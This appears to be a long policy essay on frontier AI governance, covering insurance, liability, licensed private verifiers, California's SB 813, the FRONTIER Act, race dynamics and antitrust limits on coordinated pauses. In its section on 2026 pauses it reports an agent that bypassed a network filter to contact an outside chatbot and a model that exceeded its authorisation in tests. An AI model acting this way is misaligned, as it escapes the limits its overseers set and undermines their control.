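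The third channel is procurement, in which big customers set conditions for their suppliers. Companies that want a share of the US military's $916 billion yearly budget have to meet its security standards. NASA's demands on its Apollo contractors led to advances in computing and materials that later reached civilian products. The fourth channel is due diligence, the checks investors make before putting money into a company. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP paid $65 billion in cleanup and legal costs and lost 55% of its market value. Investors then pressed the company to disclose more about its risks.

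These cases show that market pressure can change what companies do, but some of them are poor examples of how to prevent a catastrophe. Zoom and BP improved after things had gone wrong. That may be acceptable for a company that runs video calls, but BP's investors couldn't undo the spill of 4.9 million barrels of oil. NASA and the military are parts of the government, so their example is stronger evidence for the influence of demanding government customers than of private ones.

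All four channels need information. An insurer can't price a model, and an investor can't compare two developers, if each reports its own tests in its own way. Moreira Tomei and colleagues want developers to publish standard figures, such as how much computing they spend each quarter on training and how much on safety. They describe the effect of hidden information on investors with a formula:

λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI)

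I is the amount of information investors lack, λ₀ is their dislike of risk when they lack none, and λ is the dislike of risk they act on. Ignorance makes investors more cautious if s is positive and more reckless if it is negative. The paper suggests that people underestimate their own dislike of risk when a technology is fashionable. In that case, due diligence might lead investors to favor a developer that reveals little over one that is honest about its problems.

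Disclosure has costs too. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turns a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss, so they would ask small companies to disclose less. They also expect large benefits from investors. They calculate that if big funds used just 1% of their money to reward responsible AI, that would be about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the charity Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. They admit that the two sums aren't comparable. An investor who buys shares in a safer company hasn't paid for any safety research, although the company may find it easier to raise money for some.

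Moreira Tomei and colleagues present the four channels as a complement to regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. Trout likewise thinks that insurance will not work well without help from public policy.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants less government involvement than Weil does. He favors what he calls permissionless innovation, in which people may build and sell new technology without asking first, and the law deals with any harm afterwards. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a technology in advance because its risks seem too great. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) called the two approaches "try-first" and "regulate-first", and credited the try-first approach with America's lead in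 computing.

His best argument is that delay also kills people, though less visibly. In an article for Communications of the ACM from the late 2010s, he and a co-author wrote that the US drug regulator's slow approval of misoprostol, a treatment for stomach ulcers, led to as many as 15,000 deaths. They made the same argument about driverless cars. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and the article cited a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars would lead to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400. Anyone who wants a long review for every frontier model should take this argument seriously, because some of those models could help doctors and scientists save lives.

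Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe. Thierer and his co-author accepted more control over applications that pose "true and immediate threats to society", and mentioned killer robots and existential threats. So the dispute is largely about whether frontier models already belong in this category. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's test as whether a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. A danger that nobody can estimate is unlikely to meet that test until it has hurt someone.

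For everything else, Thierer would rely mostly on existing laws. *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* lists product defect law, product recalls, consumer protection law, civil rights law and the common law, which judges develop case by case. Weil thinks much of this law would not hold a frontier developer liable, and wants to make it stricter. Thierer counted "liability threats" among the burdens that discourage a founder in a dorm room or garage, and the earlier article recommended wider immunity for intermediaries when other people misuse their services.

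The article also advised governments to wait for insurance markets to develop. But insurers can sell cover only to people who expect to need it. If existing law seldom makes frontier developers pay, the wait could be long, and Thierer's approach would provide much less of the pressure Weil is counting on.

Thierer still sees a role for the federal government. In his September 2025 testimony, he argued that Congress should stop the states from regulating frontier models, partly because state officials can't see classified intelligence. He wanted a federal testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to oversee the safety of these models instead. He also said that Congress could consider new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

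Anthropic's Mythos has since divided people who favor light regulation. According to the 2026 commentary *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, now thinks developers shouldn't release models with dangerous new capabilities to the public as soon as the models are ready. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, accepts that Mythos changed the political debate but doesn't think it changed which policy is right.

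### What courts and legislatures supply

Weil and Arnold argue against relying on insurance without liability, because insurance against lawsuits is worth buying only if the lawsuits can succeed. If a state required developers to buy insurance but also protected them from claims, insurers would have little to pay out, and premiums would no longer reflect the danger.

Judges could extend the law on dynamite and tigers to AI, but they would have to wait for suitable cases. Weil prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules before they deploy a model. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which now include software and AI, according to Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability*. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The EU withdrew a separate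 proposal on AI liability, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*.

Courts and insurers also need evidence, which developers may prefer to keep to themselves. Trout describes cases in which cyber insurers provided lawyers who, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. This also kept the company from learning what had gone wrong. Trout sees no real remedy except laws that require disclosure and clarify who is liable. Laws that make companies report data breaches have already helped, he says, because insurers and their clients now have less to gain from hiding an incident.

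Kierans and colleagues argue that judges could use the voluntary risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to decide what a reasonable AI developer would have done. A developer that ignored the framework wouldn't have broken any law, but might find it harder to defend itself in court.

Compulsory insurance would involve the government still more. Weil acknowledges that regulators would have to estimate the greatest harm a model is likely to do before setting the amount of cover required. A licensing authority would face much the same problem. And if no insurer or investor would back the model, the developer couldn't deploy it, just as if an authority had refused a licence. The main advantage over a single authority is that a developer turned down by one insurer could try another.

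Legislatures can also remove liability. In 2005, Congress protected gun manufacturers and dealers from lawsuits over crimes that people commit with their products. Some commentators now want to protect AI developers from lawsuits in return for following transparency rules and similar requirements. Weil and Arnold oppose this because a protected developer would have much less reason to take precautions that the rules don't require.

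## The case for private regulators licensed by government

A licensing authority has to understand a model well enough to approve it, and an insurer well enough to price its risk. People who favor private regulators would have the government decide how safe a model has to be and private specialists work out how to check it. The government would license these specialists and could put a careless one out of business by revoking its licence.

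Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, described the general idea in a 2017 book. She and Jack Clark applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released a few months after OpenAI's GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots. The current version is *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). When they wrote the first paper, Clark worked for OpenAI and Hadfield was affiliated with it. Clark is now at Anthropic, which would probably have to buy oversight under the system he recommends. A company might well prefer a regulator it gets to choose, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

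### Why government and industry each fall short

If a legislature forbids AI systems that discriminate in hiring, somebody has to decide which tests to run, with what data, and how large a difference between groups of applicants counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at turning laws into technical requirements like these, a weakness they call the technical deficit. Money is part of the problem. The 2020 paper points out that the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, spent about $6 billion in 2017, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Neither sum was for regulation, but the gap suggests that the company can hire more engineers than the government can.

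Governments often respond by letting industry bodies write the technical standards. Hadfield and Clark object that many choices in those standards are about values, and call the result a democratic deficit. In Europe, for example, people can ask search engines to remove certain results about them. The search engines decide on the requests themselves, and in 2016 Google estimated that its internal panels were handling close to 600 a day, according to Hadfield and Clark. Frontier AI raises larger questions of this kind. Anthropic's engineers may know how to make a model less useful to someone planning a cyberattack, but they have no special right to decide how much of that danger the public should accept in return for faster medical research.

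### How a regulatory market would work

The design involves a government, the companies it wants to regulate, and private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. The government sets an outcome. For a bank that uses AI to approve payments, this might be a maximum share of fraudulent payments. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve the outcome. The bank must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government then audits the regulators to check whether they are achieving the outcome.

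The bank's regulator could write rules and penalise the bank for breaking them, much as a public agency would. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to invent new tools. A regulator might build software that constantly samples the bank's payments and checks how well its AI is working. If the software caught more fraud at a lower cost, other banks would want to switch to that regulator, so investors would have a reason to fund the software. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such tools.

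Governments already use rules that set a required result and let the company choose the method. A regulatory market puts an outside specialist between the government and the company, so that the company doesn't judge its own methods. It also differs from self-regulation because a government that answers to voters chooses the result.

Private regulation has a precedent in the clothing industry. After the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, H&M and other European retailers signed an agreement that let outside arbitrators enforce safety standards at their suppliers. No law required the retailers to sign, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require AI companies to take part, although the 2020 paper suggested that voluntary schemes could come first. The idea has also attracted people who used to prefer much less government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had long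 wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but in 2024 he called for a market in AI testing companies.

Hadfield and Clark also see an international advantage. A private regulator could hold licences in many countries and adapt its service to each, so a developer might deal with one regulator instead of dozens. Countries could agree to recognise each other's tests. A government with unusual demands could still make them, but it might have to pay more for oversight or do the work itself.

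The 2020 paper doesn't claim that regulatory markets will suit every case, and it cites the credit rating agencies' role in the 2008 financial crisis as one of its warnings about private oversight.

### Whether the government could tell a good regulator from a bad one

The design depends on the government being able to see results. That is easy enough with payments, because a bank makes thousands of them a day and soon finds out which were fraudulent. It is harder with catastrophes, because they are rare. Suppose two private regulators each oversee two frontier developers for ten years. The good regulator keeps each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the bad one lets it rise to 1 in 100. The good regulator has a 98% chance of getting through the ten years without a catastrophe, but the bad one still has an 82% chance, despite allowing ten times the risk.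 The government would probably see no catastrophe under either regulator.

Officials could look at smaller incidents instead, such as stolen model weights or an AI agent that ignores its instructions. These happen more often and would reveal some careless regulators. But a regulator that is good at preventing thefts isn't necessarily good at keeping a model from helping someone design a virus.

Hadfield and Clark would also let the government set a principle rather than a number, for instance that driverless cars should have reasonably few accidents. A similar principle for catastrophes would be easy to write, but the government would still have to judge whether an applicant's methods satisfied it, which requires some of the expertise that governments are said to lack. But judging a few sets of methods would be less work than testing every model.

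Better tests offer more hope, and several firms with money at stake may develop them sooner than a single public agency would. The licence is a weaker safeguard against catastrophe than against fraud.

### Ball's voluntary bargain

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that were certified would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer. The protection wouldn't extend to claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

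When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI. He also held positions at two think tanks, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation.

Ball doubts that one central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He doesn't claim to know which private approach is best, so he wants several to compete to find out. He would also have certifiers examine the whole company rather than one model, because developers update their models almost weekly. Older legal thresholds also failed to cover some of the first "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from additional training at the end. A certifier that examined the company would also see its internal models and security. It could help rival developers share safety research, which they might hesitate to do directly for fear of breaking antitrust law.

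Because developers can refuse to join, the certifying bodies can't ask for much more than the protection is worth. Suppose certification and the precautions it requires cost a developer $15 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $40 million a year in liability for misuse gains by joining, but one that expects to pay $4 million should stay out. Weil thinks that under negligence law a developer would probably owe nothing if a stranger got around its safeguards. If he is right, Ball's proposal would protect developers from lawsuits they would usually win anyway. Some might still join to avoid the small chance of an enormous verdict.

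The bargain also weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses its model to do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year, which is roughly the most it would spend to be rid of the claims. A precaution that costs $300 million and removes the danger would be well worth it to society, but no certifying body could get the developer to accept it. Hadfield and Clark's system would not let the developer refuse.

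Weil and Arnold's objection to liability shields also applies here, because a certified developer would have less reason to take precautions that its certifier hadn't thought of. But Ball's protection is narrower than some. It covers only misuse by customers, so a developer whose agent attacked another company without being told to would presumably still be liable.

### What California enacted

California started with a bargain much like Ball's. In 2025, its bill SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This protection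 was weaker than Ball's because a victim could overcome the presumption, but it wasn't limited to misuse by customers.

Fathom had a large part in the bill. An Office of Senate Floor Analyses report on the January 2026 version names Fathom as the bill's source. A Fathom author later wrote in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that colleagues there had developed the independent verification organisation (IVO) model, and that bills, studies and pilots are spreading the idea through the states, from California to Connecticut.

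Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much milder law on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no presumption in favor of the developer. A court can treat an audit as relevant, but not as conclusive. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable, and developers don't have to hire a verifier.

The state's Government Operations Agency will designate the IVOs. By January 1, 2028, it must publish its criteria and develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company must not control the IVO. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on any funding changes relevant to its independence.

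Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law, which he wrote, a voluntary framework and the first of its kind in the country. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the agency's deadline, so there may be no designated verifiers during 2027.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, and that companies can already arrange independent tests. The two laws mostly help people tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one. That could help an insurer or a hospital that insists on an audit before it signs a contract. And if most developers bought audits, customers might start to doubt those that didn't. None of this helps much when the people at risk aren't customers and the developer would rather not know what an auditor would find.

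The agency's plan of November 16 would close this gap by making verification compulsory. Until the legislature acts on the plan, developers will not have to use the verifiers that California approves.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The federal bill is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. It grew out of a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. That draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the verifiers, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. On July 23, the two introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

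The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents, generally within 72 hours. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and took in more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The top tier consists of developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. Only they must hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in this tier.

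The table compares the July bill with California's law.

| | SB 813, final text | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a verifier | Nobody | Developers in the top tier |
| Who licenses verifiers | California's Government Operations Agency | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who pays | The assessed company may pay, whatever the result | The developer hires the verifier, and regulations would cover funding and conflicts of interest |
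| Effect of a good result | A court may consider it | No shield from lawsuits for the developer |
| Effect of a bad result | No liability for that alone | The developer must report its response, and the Commerce Secretary may suspend the model if catastrophe is imminent |
| Power to remove a verifier | The agency must write the procedures | The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on certain findings |

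An IVO would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report from the government. It would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted documents. Its assessments would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, which is an improvement on Gottheimer's review before release.

### What counts as safe enough

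An IVO would have to decide whether a developer's precautions are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The IVO would have to consider both the probability and the size of the benefits and harms.

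Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits, and the worst accident it could cause would cost $10 trillion. The model passes only if the chance of that accident is below 0.5%. One competent verifier might estimate 0.1% and another 1%, and nobody could prove either wrong. Congress would have chosen the principle, as Hadfield and Clark want, but a private firm would supply the estimate that determines the result. The Commerce Department could narrow the range by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but it doesn't know the true probability either.

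The test also seems too easy to pass when the benefits are large. If the chance of the accident is 0.4%, the expected harm is $40 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance would reduce that by $20 billion. Shavell's approach of minimising the total cost of care and harm would require the safeguard, but the bill's definition apparently wouldn't, because the $50 billion in benefits already outweighs the expected harm.

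If the IVO finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then gives its opinion on whether that is enough. The section on verification sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refuses access or doesn't file its reports. It sets no fine for failing the assessment, though regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

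An IVO that believes a catastrophe is imminent would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A model that fails the safety test without posing an immediate danger could stay in use while the developer and the IVO argue.

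The summary also describes these orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to state the basis for each order, which Anthropic says the government did not do in its June letter. But they could perhaps avoid the requirement by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as export control.

### How the government would control the verifiers

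The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The same would apply if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report their doubts. Fathom praises the bill for the power to revoke licences, and for leaving verifiers free to improve their methods instead of writing one test into law.

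After a catastrophe, a verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence. The bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over the resulting losses, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. Even then, victims would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in property couldn't sue the verifier. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one verdict could bankrupt a small testing firm. But the immunity removes most of the pressure that Weil wants lawsuits to create, at least for the verifier.

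With about five compulsory clients, the market might also be too small for much competition. It could perhaps support two or three verifiers, and a government that had licensed only two might hesitate to shut one down. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report each year on the verifiers' number, capacity and independence. Developers would choose and pay the verifiers, which is a separate and serious threat to their independence.

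The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for computing. A newcomer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing could therefore escape the law. The bill does count computing used in later training as well as in the original run, so it should cover the reasoning models that Ball says older rules missed.

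The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was a fellow, supports having specialists do the assessments while the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. But the department has to be able to tell a good specialist from a bad one. The commentary *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the new office in one line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks, for verifiers and for deciding when a changed model counts as substantially modified. Before granting a licence, the same official would have to find every element of the applicant's plan adequate. Panels of outside experts could help, but a weak office would leave the government as dependent on the verifiers as it now is on the developers.

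Compulsory verification would also start slowly. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one able to take clients. If the bill had become law at the start of 2027, the rules would have been due that summer, and the first assessments might not have come until the second half of 2028.

### The November rewriting

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the broader AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then the Democrats won both houses in the midterms. By December 1, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise.

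The biggest change is that Rep. Lori Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California could still set stricter rules. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. SB 813 would probably have survived because it imposes no obligations on developers, but California's November plan for compulsory verification would have conflicted with the ban.

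A single national standard was one of the bill's main attractions for its supporters. Obernolte's office and Peters, a Democratic sponsor, both said it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The new version would offer less to developers that want one set of rules, but states would keep the power to act if the federal verifiers proved too lenient. That power seems worth keeping while nobody knows which tests work, although satisfying several regulators at once will be a burden for developers.

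Trahan's bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Like Gottheimer's and Lieu's bills, it will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed it.

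## Whether developers restrain themselves under competition

Approval rules, lawsuits and licensed verifiers all cost money, and most of that spending would be unnecessary if frontier developers were careful without them. Developers have some reason to be careful, because a serious accident would drive away customers, and many of the people who run these companies seem sincerely worried about AI. But every developer also has rivals, and it can lose to them if they are less careful.

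### Why careful companies might race

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion. If both take full care, they split it. If only one cuts its safety work, it launches first and takes $80 billion, but its model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both businesses. If both cut, they split the market again, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The table shows each developer's expected earnings in billions of dollars, with A's first.

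| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| A cuts safety | 64, 16 | 32, 32 |

A earns more by cutting safety whatever B does: $64 billion instead of $50 billion if B is careful, and $32 billion instead of $16 billion if B isn't. B is in the same position, so both cut safety, and each ends up $18 billion worse off than if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers. The figures leave out the harm the disaster would do to everyone else.

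The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to cut safety. If the chance of disaster were 40% instead of 20%, A would rather take care as long as B did (50 against 48), but would still cut safety if B did (18 against 12). Each developer would then take care if it were confident that the other would. Since nobody knows the real chance, a worried developer might take care while a more optimistic rival cuts safety, and the worried one would then have to cut safety too or fall behind.

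*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal version of the argument. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

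Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity brings these figures down to 0% and 60%.

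Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. In the last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader with a rival close behind takes little care. Today's developers publish their models' test scores, so they are probably closer to the last case than to the first. The model covers information about capabilities but not teams' ability to check each other's precautions, which might well make them safer.

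The model has a single race with a single winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, so they can respond when a rival reduces its safety precautions, and customers can leave after a bad release. This could support more caution than the formulas predict. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each reduction adds, which no real developer knows.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also favor safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed and gets others to compete on safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a December commentary that quotes this account,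 objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by taking part in it and could set the same example from second place.

### What companies did with their promises

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed about three quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

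Wang and colleagues gave the companies an average score of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Every company had described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared safety information with the government. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average there was 17% or 23%, depending on which Palantir score is used, since the paper gives it zero in one place and full marks in another.

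These scores measure public evidence of good conduct, so a company with excellent security might score zero because it keeps the details secret. A high score also doesn't prove that the promise made a difference, because the company might have done the same thing anyway. Encouragingly, the companies closest to the frontier did best. But the top six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes advice on meeting such commitments, so they may just be better at documenting what they do.

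The commitments also had no enforcement mechanism. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said yes, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

Most of these promises were easier to keep than a promise to hold back a model while competitors catch up. Anthropic had made one of the harder promises, to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a narrow lead means less care.

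The change to Anthropic's pledge is strong evidence that competition weakens promises, because Anthropic has done more than most companies to present itself as careful. It doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful in practice. The new policy also introduced regular reports on risk, and a company that admits it won't stop alone may be more honest than one that never says whether it would. But outsiders who had relied on the old pledge learned that Anthropic could change it whenever it wanted.

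### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. Axios reported in July that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

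OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

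Under a strict reading of the payoff table, none of this would have happened. OpenAI gave up some time, which is valuable in a race. So developers can slow down for safety even when they are competing.

Their reasons for slowing down are less clear. The summer pauses came after publicly known break-ins, when customers were watching and Lieu had already introduced his kill-switch bill. OpenAI and Anthropic may have acted from conscience, from fear of regulation, or because they had to fix security holes first, and any of these would have led to the same pause. The pauses also overlapped, so neither company was paused for long while the other trained at full speed. A pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

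The shelved release is better evidence of self-restraint. OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and the company held the model back before it could harm customers. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to do so, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Holding back a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people would be stronger evidence. OpenAI also decided for itself how reliable the model had to be, and another company with the same results might have released it.

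All of this restraint also followed a warning of some kind, from an accident or a test, and a catastrophe might come without one.

### Asking for a lawful way to slow down

The developers' own employees don't seem to think goodwill is enough. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the signatories, who include people who make these decisions, as admitting to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is nearly the situation shown in the payoff table.

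On September 12, Amodei went further and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the developer does what it claims. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he also wants restrictions on chip sales to keep China from overtaking the United States in the meantime.

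Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The four companies all want to slow down, but American antitrust law makes it difficult for them to do so together because it punishes competitors who agree to limit what they produce.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a court might condemn a joint pause without hearing any justification for it. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without doing so, because such agreements so rarely help anyone but the companies. A joint pause might fall into this category because it is an agreement not to develop or sell something for a while.

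Even a court willing to hear the justification might not accept safety as one. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the law, which assumes competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with them. But a developer's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

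The legal risk also depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and tells its competitors. They then stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no reason to expect the others to stop. A signed agreement would be more reliable and much easier to prosecute. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor. That is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

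Felstead's analysis suggests that antitrust law can stop companies from escaping a prisoner's dilemma by making an agreement. In the table, each company gains $18 billion if both take care, but each needs to be able to rely on the other to do so. Verification and penalties for cheating would let them rely on each other, but would also prove to a court that they had an agreement.

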